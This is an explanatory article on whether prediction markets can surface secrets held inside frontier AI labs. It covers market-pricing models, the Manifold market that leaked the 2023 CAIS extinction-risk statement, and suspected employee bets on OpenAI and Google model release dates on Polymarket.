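# Can prediction markets reveal what insiders at frontier AI labs know?

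## How one trader's knowledge gets into a market price

In a prediction market, people trade contracts on future events, such as who will win an election or whether a company will release a product by the end of the month. Each contract pays a fixed sum, usually one dollar, if the event happens and nothing if it does not, so its price can serve as a rough probability. *The Wisdom of the Crowds* (Lux and Sapozhnikov, 2026) traces the practice to sixteenth-century wagers on who would succeed the pope, and dates the first modern electronic version to 1988, at the University of Iowa. It puts trading volume at nearly $64 billion for 2025 and projects $325 billion for 2026. Sports account for an estimated 90 percent of trading volume.

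Some of the remaining contracts concern artificial intelligence. At the companies that build the most advanced systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, a few hundred people learn what a new model can do before anyone else. Governments and researchers would like early warning of a capability jump, meaning an advance much larger or earlier than outside forecasters expected. Most people who could give that warning have promised their employers to keep quiet, but they can make money by trading on what they know in a prediction market, often anonymously. Whether their knowledge reaches public prices soon enough to be useful depends first on how a price forms.

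### Event contracts and where they trade

Suppose a venue lists the question "Will this company release a certain model by 31 March?" and a Yes share costs $0.10. A buyer gains $0.90 per share if the release comes in time and loses $0.10 if it does not. A trader who thinks the chance is above 10 percent expects to profit by buying Yes, and one who thinks it is lower expects to profit by buying No at about $0.90. A contract like this, on whether something happens by a set date, is called a deadline contract. Its settlement rule, the text and named source that decide whether it pays, can matter as much as the event itself.

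The two dominant real-money venues, Polymarket and Kalshi, run order books, which are lists of standing offers to buy (bids) or sell (asks) at a stated price. No bookmaker sets the odds. A new Polymarket contract has no price until one trader offers, say, $0.60 for Yes and another offers $0.40 for No. Polymarket converts their combined dollar into one Yes share and one No share. After that, the site displays the midpoint between the highest bid and the lowest ask. In Polymarket's example, a best bid of $0.34 and a best ask of $0.40 are displayed as 37 percent, although nobody is offering to trade at $0.37. When the gap is wider than ten cents, the site instead displays the price of the last trade, which may be old in a quiet market.

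How far a trade moves the price also depends on how many contracts other traders are offering to buy or sell. The sample order book in Kalshi's *The Orderbook* has 5,010 Yes contracts for sale at $0.74 and bids for 75,000 at $0.71. A buyer could push the price up by spending about $3,700 on all the contracts for sale at $0.74, while a seller would have to sell 75,000 contracts to push it below $0.71. In a thin market, one with few traders and little money on offer, a small order moves the price a long way.

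Kalshi is a federally regulated American exchange that settles in dollars. Polymarket settles on a blockchain, and its main exchange operates offshore. Lux and Sapozhnikov describe how it has also bought a licensed exchange and begun to admit some American users. The blockchain makes Polymarket's trades public, under account addresses instead of names.

Manifold uses play money called mana. New users receive 1,000 mana, which they cannot turn into cash. Any user can write a question and later decide how it resolves. Manifold first matches an order with other users' standing offers, then sends whatever remains to an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. The fee for creating a question funds this program, and Manifold tells users who add more mana to it to expect a loss.

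Metaculus is a forecasting platform, and its *Less Noise, More Truth* states that it is not a prediction market. Users enter probabilities rather than buying shares or staking money, and the site combines all the entries into a time-weighted "Community Prediction". Accurate forecasters earn medals, leaderboard places and sometimes cash prizes.

### Aggregation and transmission

The usual case for prediction markets is that they aggregate information, combining many partial pieces into one price. The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic statement of this idea when he wrote of "knowledge which is not given to anyone in its totality". One trader has seen frost in an orange grove, another knows the state of the warehouses, and the price of orange juice responds to both. As evidence that this works, the economist Robin Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial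 Information Aggregation*, cites findings that orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts and that the Iowa markets were more accurate than major polls in 451 of 591 comparisons.

A lab secret is a different kind of knowledge. If ten employees have watched a model solve a famous open problem, each of them knows the whole fact, and a thousand outside traders know none of it. Pooling the outsiders' views can't reveal the secret, however many of them there are or how carefully they think. At least one of the ten employees has to trade for their near-certain knowledge to get into the price.

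An employee who knows the answer can put more weight behind her estimate in a market than on a forecasting platform. On Metaculus she can enter 99 percent, but she counts as one forecaster among many. In a market she can keep buying until the price reaches her estimate or her money runs out. Even so, Metaculus tended to update sooner than Manifold on the questions compared in *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The explanation offered in the discussion there was that more people revised their forecasts on Metaculus, and that well-traded markets should be quicker because the first person to trade on news takes the profit. The size of that profit matters because it might also lead insiders to trade on secrets.

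### What a secret earns

For one kind of automated market maker the sum is exact. Hanson began from scoring rules, which are formulas for paying a forecaster according to how well the forecast turns out. Under the logarithmic rule the payment is a constant plus b × ln(r), where r is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who wants the highest expected payment does best by reporting her true belief. Hanson turned this into a market by letting anyone replace the current forecast, on condition that the newcomer pays off the previous forecaster under the same rule. A trader who changes the probability of an outcome from p(old) to p(new) therefore receives, if that outcome occurs,

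b × ln( p(new) / p(old) )

and the sum is negative if she moved the probability the wrong way. The same market can run on shares. If traders hold Y shares of Yes and N shares of No, counting from an even starting price, the price of Yes is

e^(Y/b) / ( e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b) ).

The number b is the liquidity parameter. The larger it is, the more shares a trader must buy to move the price by a given amount.

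Suppose b = 1,000 and the price is 0.10. An insider who knows that the event will happen buys Yes shares until the price reaches 0.90. She buys 1,000 × 2 ln 9, or about 4,394 shares, for 1,000 × ln 9, or about 2,197 dollars, an average of 50 cents a share. When the event happens, the shares pay 4,394 dollars, so she gains about 2,197 dollars. If she had been wrong, she would have lost the 2,197 dollars she paid.

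She has little reason to push the price higher. Moving it from 0.90 to 0.99 would cost another 2,303 and add only 95 to her gain if the contract pays, so it is worthwhile only if she is more than 96 percent sure that it will. Doubts about the settlement rule could be enough to keep her below that threshold.

Every figure in the example scales with b. At b = 100 the same secret earns 220 dollars, and at b = 100,000 it earns about 220,000. An employee who could lose her job over the bet would have little reason to risk it for 220 dollars, so a thin market pays too little even for an important secret. In a deep market, though, a trader with little money barely moves the price. An insider with only 500 dollars would raise it from 0.10 to about 0.45 when b is 1,000, but only to about 0.14 when b is 10,000. On an order book, the standing offers take the place of b, and an insider can profit only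 from the shares that other people are willing to sell her cheaply.

In Hanson's design, a sponsor provides the money and can lose only a limited amount. With a starting price of 0.10 and b = 1,000, the sponsor pays out at most 2,303 if the event happens, and at most 325 on average if 0.10 was a fair estimate. The number of traders does not change these limits. If one employee moves the price from 0.10 to 0.30 and a colleague then moves it from 0.30 to 0.90, each gains 1,099 if the event happens, and together they gain what one of them could have gained alone. People who share a secret therefore have a reason to trade before the others do. The design also works with few traders. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, pointed out that in a thin market it acts as a simple scoring rule, which pays a lone forecaster for an honest estimate.

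### An insider among noise traders

Hanson's program follows the same formula no matter who is buying. On an order book, most quotes come from people and firms who worry about who is buying, so an insider who placed one very large order would give herself away. *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle, 1985) shows how she should trade instead.

His model has a single insider who knows what the asset will finally be worth, noise traders whose orders are random, and competing market makers who set the price. The market makers see only the total of all orders. They cannot tell the insider's part from the rest, so they raise the price a little whenever buying exceeds selling:

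new price = old price + λ × (insider's order + noise traders' orders)

The Greek letter lambda, λ, stands for price impact, the amount by which each extra share bought raises the price. With one round of trading, Kyle's solution is

λ = ½ × (σ_v / σ_u)

where σ_v measures how uncertain the market makers are about the value and σ_u measures the usual size of the noise traders' orders. The insider's expected profit is ½ × σ_v × σ_u. For a contract at 0.10, σ_v is 0.3. If σ_u is 10,000 shares, an order for 1,000 shares moves the price by 1.5 cents and the insider can expect to make about $1,500. If σ_u is 1,000 shares, the same order moves the price by 15 cents and she can expect $150. (Kyle assumes a bell-shaped range of values where an event contract ends at zero or one, so these figures give only the scale.)

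In Kyle's model, doubling the noise trading doubles the insider's profit but doesn't change the accuracy of the price, because she doubles her own orders too. In a single round of trading, half of her information enters the price regardless of the amount of noise trading, so a thin market should reveal a secret as well as a deep one. But the model assumes that an insider is present and that nothing deters her from trading. It therefore leaves out the main weakness of a thin market, which is that it may not attract her. A real employee could lose her job and perhaps be prosecuted, so she may never open an account to make $150, in which case the price contains only noise.

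When there are many rounds of trading, the insider spreads her orders across them. In the limit of continuous trading, her information enters the price at a constant rate, so half of the original uncertainty (measured as variance) remains at the halfway point and none at the end. She earns twice what she would from a single round. Her orders are small compared with the noise traders' orders, but they all go in the same direction, so she determines where the price ends up. The market makers see the price move up and down with no visible trend.

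The price moves early, and in the model it is always the best estimate the order flow allows. But it is an imperfect warning, because an outsider looking at the chart can't tell the insider's steady buying from chance. Kyle's insider also knows when trading will end, and no colleague can trade ahead of her. A lab employee may lack these advantages.

### Who takes the other side

An insider's gains come from other traders' losses, and the people who lose most often have a reason to protect themselves. Market makers face adverse selection, meaning that the customers most eager to trade with them are those who know something they do not. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) showed that adverse selection alone can create a gap between the buying and selling price, even when the market maker has no costs and makes no profit.

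In their model, customers arrive one at a time, and each may buy one share, sell one share or leave. The market maker sets the ask at the share's expected value if the next customer wants to buy, and the bid at its expected value if the next customer wants to sell. Suppose the fair chance of an event is 10 percent, one customer in five is an insider who knows the outcome, and the others buy or sell at random. The ask is then about 14 cents and the bid about 7. If half of the customers are insiders, the ask rises to 25 cents and the bid falls below 4.

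Trading still moves the insider's information into the price, even if nobody identifies the insider. If one customer in five is an insider, each purchase multiplies the market maker's odds by 1.5, and eleven more purchases than sales raise the price from 0.10 to just above 0.90. When the event is going to happen, this takes 55 customers on average.

Trading can also stop altogether. If insiders are too numerous or too well informed, and the other customers are unwilling to trade at bad prices, no pair of prices lets the market maker break even. Glosten and Milgrom argue that trading then doesn't resume until the insiders leave or their information comes out some other way. Customers who will bet at almost any price prevent this, and sports markets attract plenty of them. A contract on an unannounced result at an AI lab is more vulnerable, because someone who wants to buy a lot of it probably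 has inside information.

Real liquidity providers behave much as this theory predicts. Polymarket used an automated market maker before it adopted an order book, and Parshant's (2025) master's thesis compared the two. Under the automated design, people who funded the trading pool lost most of their potential profit because the pool was left holding shares that became worthless when the event resolved. Many withdrew their money before resolution, when a trader with late inside information would have needed it to trade against. Providing liquidity on the order book, where traders can adjust their quotes, paid significantly better. Kalshi has tried to keep quotes available through its *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions*, which took effect in March 2024 and require participants to quote in designated contracts during specified hours.

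A more basic puzzle is why anyone would bet against a possible insider. Milgrom and Stokey (1982) proved in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* that under certain conditions nobody would. Their traders have already done all the trading they need for insurance or cash, they agree on how to interpret evidence, and each knows that the others are rational, knows that the others know it, and so on. New private information then produces no trade, because each trader treats another's willingness to bet as evidence of what that person has seen.

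The paper's example is a one-dollar bet at even odds between two people, say Ann and Bob, who each know a little about which of five situations they are in. The true situation is 3. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, and Bob only that it is 2 or 3, so each sees a two-thirds chance of winning. If they reason no further, they bet. But suppose each also considers when the other would refuse. In situation 1, Bob would know the situation exactly and would decline. So if Ann knew only that it was 1 or 2 and Bob accepted, she could infer that it was 2, where she would probably lose, and she would decline too. By the same reasoning from the other end, Bob declines whenever he knows only that it is 4 or 5. In the true situation, Ann can therefore infer from Bob's acceptance that it is 3, not 4. Her chance of winning in situation 3 is exactly one half, so if she dislikes risk even slightly, she turns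 the bet down.

People do trade, so one or more of the conditions must fail in practice. *Learning and Belief Based Trade*, a later economics paper, suggests that the assumption of shared starting beliefs may be too strong. Hanson remarks that speculation seems irrational for most participants, and that betting markets produce good estimates anyway. Some people bet for fun, some overrate their own judgement, and a few are hedging a risk elsewhere. Insiders profit from the losses of these people, who are called noise traders. Where noise traders are scarce, a sponsor has to supply the money to give insiders a reason to trade, as in Hanson's design and, with play money, on Manifold.

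### Five conditions for an early warning

For a market price to warn the public of something known only inside a lab, five conditions have to hold together.

1. A contract on the right event exists. Someone must write the question while the fact is still secret, with a settlement rule that pays on the thing that matters. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, audited the publicly documented cases of suspected insider trading on Polymarket and found that they were systematically deadline contracts, on which private knowledge of timing is enough to win. A capability that no outsider has imagined will usually have no contract.

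2. Someone who knows trades. The depth of the market limits what an insider can earn, and she must set that against her salary, her shares in the company and the risk of being caught.

3. The price moves. Her order has to be large next to the standing offers, and other traders must not push the price straight back.

4. Outsiders can tell the move from noise. An insider has every reason to blend in, and a jump might equally come from a confident fool or from someone trying to push the price. Nechepurenko notes that existing methods of detection work almost entirely after the fact, using such evidence as how much a trader won.

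5. Enough time remains to act. Lead time runs from the moment the price move becomes readable to the public announcement, and the first trade may come well before that clock starts.

If each condition had an independent 70 percent chance of holding, all five would hold about one time in six. In practice the conditions are not independent, and some conflict. An insider who buys everything at once causes a visible price jump, but she has most reason to do that when the announcement is close or a colleague may buy first, and by then little time is left. A patient insider starts earlier, but her buying is much harder to distinguish from noise.

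## The 2023 statement on AI extinction risk, revealed by a play-money market

In May 2023, a few people bet in a Manifold market on a forthcoming public statement that was still secret. It came from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, and its single sentence put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Several of the bettors later explained their methods.

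Hundreds of people knew about the statement before the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) released it on 30 May, because more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had already signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the text went first to a few prominent researchers and then to several of the major labs, where some employees signed it. CAIS confirmed the signatures by email or through personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

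### Ten days of trading

On 20 May a new Manifold user called Quinesweeper, who knew that a statement was coming, opened three markets on whether there would be "another well-recognized letter/statement on AI risk" by the end of May, June and July. "Another" referred to a letter that March in which more than 1,000 technologists had called for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

Manifold published its own account of what followed, based partly on interviews with the traders. The May contract opened at 50 percent, and people who had seen no sign of a statement quickly bid it down to 10 percent. Within hours a well-known user called firstuserhere, who works on AI, began buying Yes. His bets were about 300 mana ($3) each, but the market was so thin that each one made the price jump. Other traders pushed the price back down every time.

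Quinesweeper started buying the next day, and people suspected that he either had inside information or was planning a fraud, since the creator of a Manifold market decides how it resolves. Manifold promised to correct any false resolution so that traders could bet on the event alone.

CAIS then privately asked Quinesweeper to delete the market. He sold his Yes shares, which lowered the price, and on 23 May he asked Manifold whether it could delete a market at an organisation's request. Manifold replied that it had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets, and suggested quieter measures. It learned only afterwards that the organisation was CAIS. Quinesweeper removed the market from public listings, hid some of the comments and changed his username, which had been his real name. Other users noticed and began sharing links to the market.

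Also on 23 May, a user called Hyperion, who had seen the letter, the signatories and the release date, told two other users. All three bet heavily on Yes. Hyperion said that the traders betting the price back down then put the market on Manifold's front page. Firstuserhere recognised former colleagues among the buyers, contacted them privately and learned the planned date. He had earlier denied having inside information, which he said was true at the time, but after learning the date he stopped commenting and kept buying.

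The insiders also tried to disguise what they were doing. Hyperion's group filled the comments with a block of copied text, and one of them made memes, until some users believed the price was high only as a joke. Several insiders agreed not to buy above 55 percent, to keep the shares cheap.

On the morning of 30 May the price was 59 percent. At 10:06 British time Katja Grace, a writer on AI who had signed the statement, bought Yes shares until the price reached 92 percent. She had heard a rumour of the release time, stayed up refreshing the CAIS page, and bet as soon as the statement appeared there. CAIS announced the statement on Twitter at 10:30.

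### How the No bettors held the price down

For much of the final week the May contract traded near 50 percent, although at least four people buying it knew the planned release date. The price stayed there partly because No bettors kept pushing it down, which gave the insiders more chances to buy cheaply. Without these noise traders, a few small bets would have raised the price most of the way on the first day, but nobody would have had much reason to take a $3 bet seriously.

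A trader called Mira also helped keep the price in the middle, with standing orders to buy Yes when the price fell to 40 percent and No when it rose to 60. A No share cost 40 cents when Yes was at 60, so one share of each cost 80 cents in total and paid a dollar whatever happened. Orders like these absorb buying at the top of the range and selling at the bottom. They earn money from the swings without reflecting any view about the event.

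The insiders' agreement had the largest effect on what the public could learn. They knew one another and could see each other's trades, so they could act more like the single patient insider in Kyle's model instead of racing to buy first. Their patience misled anyone who used the price as a forecast, because the price implied a probability near 50% when the buyers thought the event nearly certain.

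The price was hard to read even for Jack, Manifold's top trader at the time, who was 95 percent sure that somebody had inside information. He noticed that firstuserhere was paying up to 90 percent in the June and July markets but, until the last few days, only 30 to 40 percent in the May market. Jack concluded that the statement was real but its date was uncertain. This matched what firstuserhere knew at first, before his former colleagues told him the date.

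On 29 May, the day before the release, Jack put the chance of a statement by the end of the month at 55 percent. He bought No in the May market and Yes in the June and July markets, sizing his bets by the Kelly criterion, a formula that uses the estimated chance and the price to set what share of one's money to bet. With an estimate of 55 percent and a price of 59, the formula puts about 7 percent of the trader's funds on No. Jack remarked afterwards that he could easily place large bets on No in May, while hardly anyone would sell him Yes in June or July. No was so easy to buy because the insiders had placed large standing orders to buy Yes. By Milgrom and Stokey's argument, a careful trader should treat an unusually willing counterparty as a warning sign.

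How much notice the market gave depends on how high the price had to rise to count as a signal. Manifold wrote that several outsiders had inferred the release one to two weeks ahead, but the market opened only ten days before the release, and the heavy buying began seven days before it. Someone who trusted the rise from 10 percent to 50 would have had several days' notice that a statement might be close, but the price didn't pass 90 percent until the statement was online. Jack's estimates for June and July, at 90 to 95 percent, were a much better guide to whether a statement was coming at all.

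Observers learned more from usernames than from the price. Manifold publishes every trade under the trader's username, and Hyperion said it was obvious early on that some of the Yes bettors worked in AI and that most of the No bettors did not. Most real-money venues do not publish usernames with trades. A commenter on *Manifold spin-off MNX*, the announcement of a real-money venue, argued that anonymous betting loses most of the benefit, because insiders' bets are hard to pick out from the crowd.

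### Why insiders bet for play money

Traders could not cash in their winnings, but they could have mana donated to charity at 100 mana to the dollar, according to Manifold's *Community FAQ* (2022). Near the end, after privately confronting firstuserhere, Mira gave up market-making and put more than 150,000 mana into Yes. At an average price of 59 percent, that stake would have earned about 104,000 mana, or roughly $1,040 for a charity. Most bets were far smaller. In the review *Manifold Markets* (2024), Bayesian Investor, a regular user, judged the charity option too weak to make mana more than play money for most people.

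The traders were competing for status among people they knew. Manifold says its users compete for "social prestige", and it publishes their profit rankings. In its FAQ, Manifold also described insider trading as "not only allowed, but encouraged", provided traders followed their employers' disclosure rules, reasoning that the purpose of a prediction market is to uncover hidden information.

The insiders also had little to lose. Bayesian Investor notes that play money falls outside gambling law and the rules of the American derivatives regulator. Someone who broke a promise of confidentiality to CAIS risked a friendship or a reputation, but probably not a career. A few dollars and some prestige were enough to outweigh that risk. Their trading is therefore poor evidence that a lab employee with a job at stake would do the same.

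### Leaked or predicted?

Manifold first titled its account *Manifold Predicted the AI Extinction Statement and CAIS Wanted it Deleted*. When it posted the piece on another forum, a reader objected that "predicted" was misleading because insiders had created the market and driven its price, and suggested "leaked" or "knew about" instead. Another reader defended the word, arguing that predicting something only means saying it before it happens, and that even near-certain knowledge calls for some skill because plans fall through. The first reader's side replied that people don't ordinarily describe seeing an announcement early as predicting it. Manifold changed "predicted" to "leaked" in the title on that forum.

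Both words describe part of what happened. Hyperion's group passed on a fact they had been shown. Jack and Mira had not been shown it, and worked from the pattern of other people's trades, gossip and, in Mira's case, a private conversation. That is forecasting of a kind, though it depended on the leak. A determined searcher could also have found the statement lawfully, because Google had indexed it by mistake.

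The market revealed the statement but didn't predict it, so the case doesn't show that markets can foresee events in AI. Before the insiders had bought much, outsiders first settled on a price of 10 percent. That may have been a sensible estimate, since well-known letters about AI risk don't appear every ten days, but it didn't warn anyone that the statement was coming. The rise above 10 percent came from people who knew about the statement and people who were watching them.

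An insider, Quinesweeper, also wrote the question. Otherwise there might have been no contract on the statement, and so no price for Hyperion's group to move. Relying on insiders to write the questions is awkward for an early-warning system, because the person best placed to write a precise question has promised to keep the subject quiet.

The leaked information was a date and, to a lesser extent, a list of names. Hyperion, who had seen the list, ran a side market on whether Elon Musk would sign any such letter by the end of May. Accrue's *hyperion*, a listing of that user's questions, records 16 traders and a last price of 5 percent. None of these contracts concerned what any AI system could do. Even if the main market had reached 99 percent, a government would have learned from it only that some notable letter was coming, not what it would argue or how senior its signatories would be. Manifold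 later suggested more useful questions, such as which organisation would publish the next statement and whether one signed by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would prompt discussion in the US government.

A capability is also harder to write a contract about, because a question about what an unreleased model can do has to name the ability, which may be most of the secret. A contract on whether a letter will appear by 31 May is easy to write and check, and it reveals little beyond the letter's existence.

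### Whether leaks make people more secretive

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Manifold the market had created an unnecessary risk. CAIS needed time to collect signatures and prepare for the press, and a leak could have reached journalists before it was ready. He accepted that the market improved public knowledge of whether a letter was coming, but thought a botched release would have left the public worse informed overall. Manifold agreed that early news coverage could have weakened the statement, and apologised for the stress.

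Some forum readers concluded that people whose plans leak will share them with fewer people next time, which makes it harder to organise anything that needs many participants. One reader, a lawyer, pointed out that lawyers who traded on a client's confidences would face a long suspension, and saw almost no public benefit in learning of a statement a few days early.

The opposing argument is that prediction markets exist to produce accurate prices. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Manifold's account argued that insider trading damages a stock market by undermining trust and the funding of companies, whereas in an information market it "is JUST information". *Different Markets* (2026), a paper on how the law should treat the two kinds of market, similarly argues that prediction markets benefit society mainly through the information in their prices. It concludes that regulators should restrict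 informed trading on them little, if at all, and focus on manipulation.

This reply is stronger when the hidden fact matters more. A week's notice of a press release is worth very little, and Manifold struggled to name a benefit in this case beyond building anticipation, but the same notice of a dangerous new capability could be worth a great deal. However, the reply assumes that the information will exist and circulate whether or not people trade on it. *Different Markets* accepts that insider trading in securities can undermine valuable property rights in information. CAIS made a similar complaint, that it could not have gathered 350 signatures without telling hundreds of people in confidence.

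Nothing in the episode shows that CAIS or the labs became more secretive afterwards, but commenters on LessWrong did suggest ways to avoid leaking secrets through prediction markets. One urged Manifold never to delete a market because of its subject, since careful observers would learn something from the deletion. The same commenter advised anyone who expects to hold important secrets to give up prediction markets before they have any, so that their stopping reveals nothing. Another reader thought this gave up too much and suggested taking part unpredictably or under a pseudonym. Employers can also intervene directly. A Manifold moderator recalled that a user at a large technology company had asked to have a market about the company deleted because a boss demanded it. The moderator removed the market from the public listings and told the user to cancel the bets.

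## Bets on the release dates of OpenAI and Google models

Unlike the Manifold traders, employees of OpenAI and Google who bet on Polymarket can win real money and risk losing their jobs. Polymarket lists many contracts on when companies will release their next models. These contracts suit people with inside information for two reasons. Everyone expects another model, so outsiders write the questions, and a large staff has to know the release date in advance to prepare the launch.

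### Evidence that employees bet

OpenAI has confirmed one case, which Wired reported in February 2026. The company fired an employee who, in its words, "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, OpenAI fired the employee after an internal investigation and reminded staff that its ban on using confidential information for personal gain covers prediction markets. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told employees about the firing. A spokesperson said only that it had happened earlier in the year, according to AInauten's *OpenAI Fires Employee for Prediction Market Trades*. OpenAI did not name the employee, so outsiders cannot match the case to a Polymarket account or tell whether the bets moved a price.

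Wired also published figures from Unusual Whales, a company that sells trading data. The company had flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets, going back to March 2023, as likely to come from people with inside knowledge of OpenAI. (A wallet is the blockchain account from which a Polymarket user bets, and one person can open several.) The bets were on the release dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and other products. At least 43 of the wallets had only one flagged position, and a single correct bet isn't enough to tell whether the bettor knew the release date or guessed it.

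The largest cluster came before OpenAI launched its ChatGPT web browser in October 2025. In the 40 hours before the launch, thirteen new wallets bet a total of $309,486 on its date, an average of nearly $24,000 each. Thirteen unconnected people are unlikely to have opened accounts and bet this much in the same two days by chance. One employee could have opened all the wallets, or some could have belonged to people copying the first large bet.

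Gizmodo's *Tracking Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Turning Into a Business* reports that, in one of the browser bets, a new wallet staked $40,000 on a launch before the end of the month and made $7,000. That works out to an average price of about 85 cents a share, so other traders already thought the launch very likely when it bought. If all thirteen wallets had paid the same price, they would have made about $55,000 in total.

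The sums were smaller in December 2025. The Information reported that a handful of accounts had bet, within about a week, that OpenAI would release a new language model by 13 December. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts made just over $13,000 in total, or about $3,300 each. That is little money for an employee to risk being fired over, so some of the winners may not have been insiders, or they may have been insiders who thought they wouldn't be caught.

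Repeated success is better evidence of inside knowledge than a single win. In *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets*, Dubach described Compound AI, a system of AI agents that searches Polymarket's trading records. It found accounts "oddly good at predicting OpenAI launch dates", including at least one that traded only on OpenAI events. An OpenAI employee might well trade like that, but so might a hobbyist who follows the company closely.

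### The AlphaRaccoon launch bet

The best-known suspected insider at Google traded as AlphaRaccoon. According to Gizmodo, the account made over $150,000 in November 2025 by picking the exact day Google would launch Gemini 3.0, its main model at the time. BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the winning bet was on the release of Gemini 3.0 Flash, a smaller and faster version.

The dates favour the first account. Haeju Jeong, the engineer who drew attention to AlphaRaccoon on 4 December, wrote in a post quoted by Card Player that the trader had already made the money by predicting "the early release of Gemini 3.0". Google did not release Flash until 17 December, so no bet on its launch day could have paid by 4 December. A bet that Flash would not appear by the end of November could have paid by then, which may explain the confusion.

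Federal prosecutors have since charged a Google engineer over the account's bets on Google's annual search rankings. The complaint's $2.75 million figure, quoted in *Google Engineer Peeked at Year in Search Then Monetized Inside Info* (Lee, 2026), covers about 25 of those bets and excludes the bet on the Gemini launch. An engineer with access to search data would not necessarily know a model's release date, so even if prosecutors prove their case, it would not establish that the launch bet used inside information.

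### How launch prices moved

A deadline contract normally loses value as time passes without the event. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, explains why this matters to anyone looking for leaks. In the simplest version, a release is equally likely on any day, given that it has not happened yet. If λ is that daily rate and τ is the number of days left, the fair price is

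1 − e^(−λτ).

If a contract opens at 50 cents with 30 days to run and no news arrives, its fair price falls to 21 cents with ten days left and to 11 cents with five. A price still at 50 cents five days before the deadline therefore reflects a good deal of favourable information, even though it hasn't changed. A falling price may result only from the deadline getting closer.

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so the Polymarket contract on whether it would do so by 15 August resolved to Yes. Struct, a site that displays Polymarket trades, counts 1,104 traders, 7,244 transactions and about $1 million in volume. Some of that trading took place after the launch, when holders of winning shares sold them at 99.9 cents instead of waiting for Polymarket to pay out, including one sale of 14,831 shares. The volume therefore overstates how much money was at stake while the date was still uncertain,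 and it doesn't show how early the price rose.

People traded far more on Gemini 3. Struct counted 3,568 traders and $6 million in volume on the contract for a release by 30 November. Accrue's *Gemini 3.0 released by...?* lists it as one of eight deadline contracts with a combined volume of $16.4 million. People traded another $13.5 million on contracts that each named a single day. Google released the model on 18 November. The prices below come from Accrue's *What day will Gemini 3.0 be released?*, which lists each contract's final price and its last change, apparently over one day. Subtracting the change from the final price gives the price shortly before the release.

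| Release date | Price shortly before release | Total volume |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November | 65 cents | $9.3 million |
| 19 November | 16 cents | $475,000 |
| 20 November | 8 cents | $300,000 |
| 21 November | 2 cents | $314,000 |
| 22 to 29 November (eight contracts) | 6 cents in total | $1.9 million |
| 30 November or later | 6 cents | $381,000 |

Only one of these contracts could pay out, so their prices at any one time should add up to about a dollar. They add up to $1.03, which supports the reading that they were recorded at the same time. If all thirteen outcomes were equally likely, 18 November would have had about an 8 percent chance. Traders gave it 65 percent, so they had good information about the date, but that price came only about a day ahead. Someone certain of the date could still have bought at 65 cents and made a profit of more than 50 percent. At that price, AlphaRaccoon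 would have needed to stake about $275,000 to win $150,000.

Hundreds of people also traded contracts for the wrong dates. Struct counts 448 traders on the contract for 17 November, one day too early, and 468 on the one for 22 November. Not all of them were mistaken, since every buyer of Yes needs someone betting on No. But a Yes buyer who picked the wrong day could have opened a new wallet and bet as heavily as an insider, and nobody would have written about it.

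Traders anticipated the release date of Gemini 3.0 Flash much further in advance. On 28 November 2025, they put the chance of a release at 1 percent by 30 November, 9 percent by 15 December and 91 percent by 31 December, according to ChainCatcher's *Suspected Google insider leaks the release deadline for Gemini 3.0 Flash* (2025). The last two figures imply an 82 percent chance of a release in the second half of December. Google released the model on 17 December, 19 days after those prices.

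ChainCatcher, a cryptocurrency news site, suspected that the traders behind three accounts knew the release window in advance. One account, gladitya, had bet $14,000 on that window and had earned nearly $10,000 on its only earlier trade, a bet on another Gemini release. A second had bet $17,810 and had never traded anything else. The third held over $50,000 in the market, although its previous five positions had averaged less than $50.

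These accounts could bet that a release would fall within a window by combining two contracts. A trader who buys one No share for 15 December and one Yes share for 31 December receives two dollars if the release falls between those dates, and one dollar if it comes earlier or later. At the prices of 28 November the pair cost $1.82, so it was worth buying only if the trader thought a release in that window was more than 82 percent likely. Gladitya's position was already up by more than 40 percent, so the account had bought when other traders were much less sure.

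The sharp rise in price between the two December deadlines is easier for an outsider to interpret than a single high price. General optimism about Google would have raised the prices of both contracts. For one price to be low and the other high, traders needed a reason to expect a release in the second half of December rather than earlier. They could have found one without an insider, perhaps in a press report, a hint from an executive or the timing of Google's earlier releases.

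The same difficulty affects every case here, because a price rises by the same amount whether the buyer works at the company or reads a leak online. By the last week before a launch, the date may have reached testers, business customers and journalists, and anyone who hears it from them can bet on it. Companies also reveal things by accident. Jeong noted that Google had briefly published its search rankings too early, so even in that case the public had a short chance to learn the answer. The price combines all these sources. Separating them matters a great deal for judging whether the market adds anything to reading the news, though it hardly matters to someone who only wants to know the launch date.

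### Launches the market missed

Reporters look for suspicious accounts after a successful bet, so the published cases are nearly all hits. Nechepurenko started from the contracts instead. The study scores each one by how far its price had moved towards the outcome just before the event became public:

score = (price just before the event − opening price) / (final price − opening price)

A contract that opens at 40 cents, trades at 70 cents one minute before the news and then pays a dollar scores 0.5, because half of the rise came before the news. If the price had instead fallen to 7 cents by that minute, the score would be −0.55.

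That was also the median score for military and corporate events in the more recent of the study's two periods. On a typical contract in this group, the price was further from the eventual outcome just before the event than when trading opened. Part of the fall was the ordinary effect of time passing, but the median was still −0.34 after correcting for this. The evidence is weak, since Nechepurenko could score only 88 of 12,708 candidate contracts across all categories, and only 12 of those scores held up when the assumed time of the news was shifted slightly. The group also mixes company announcements with military strikes. Still, these results do not support the idea that prices usually rise before a corporate secret comes out.

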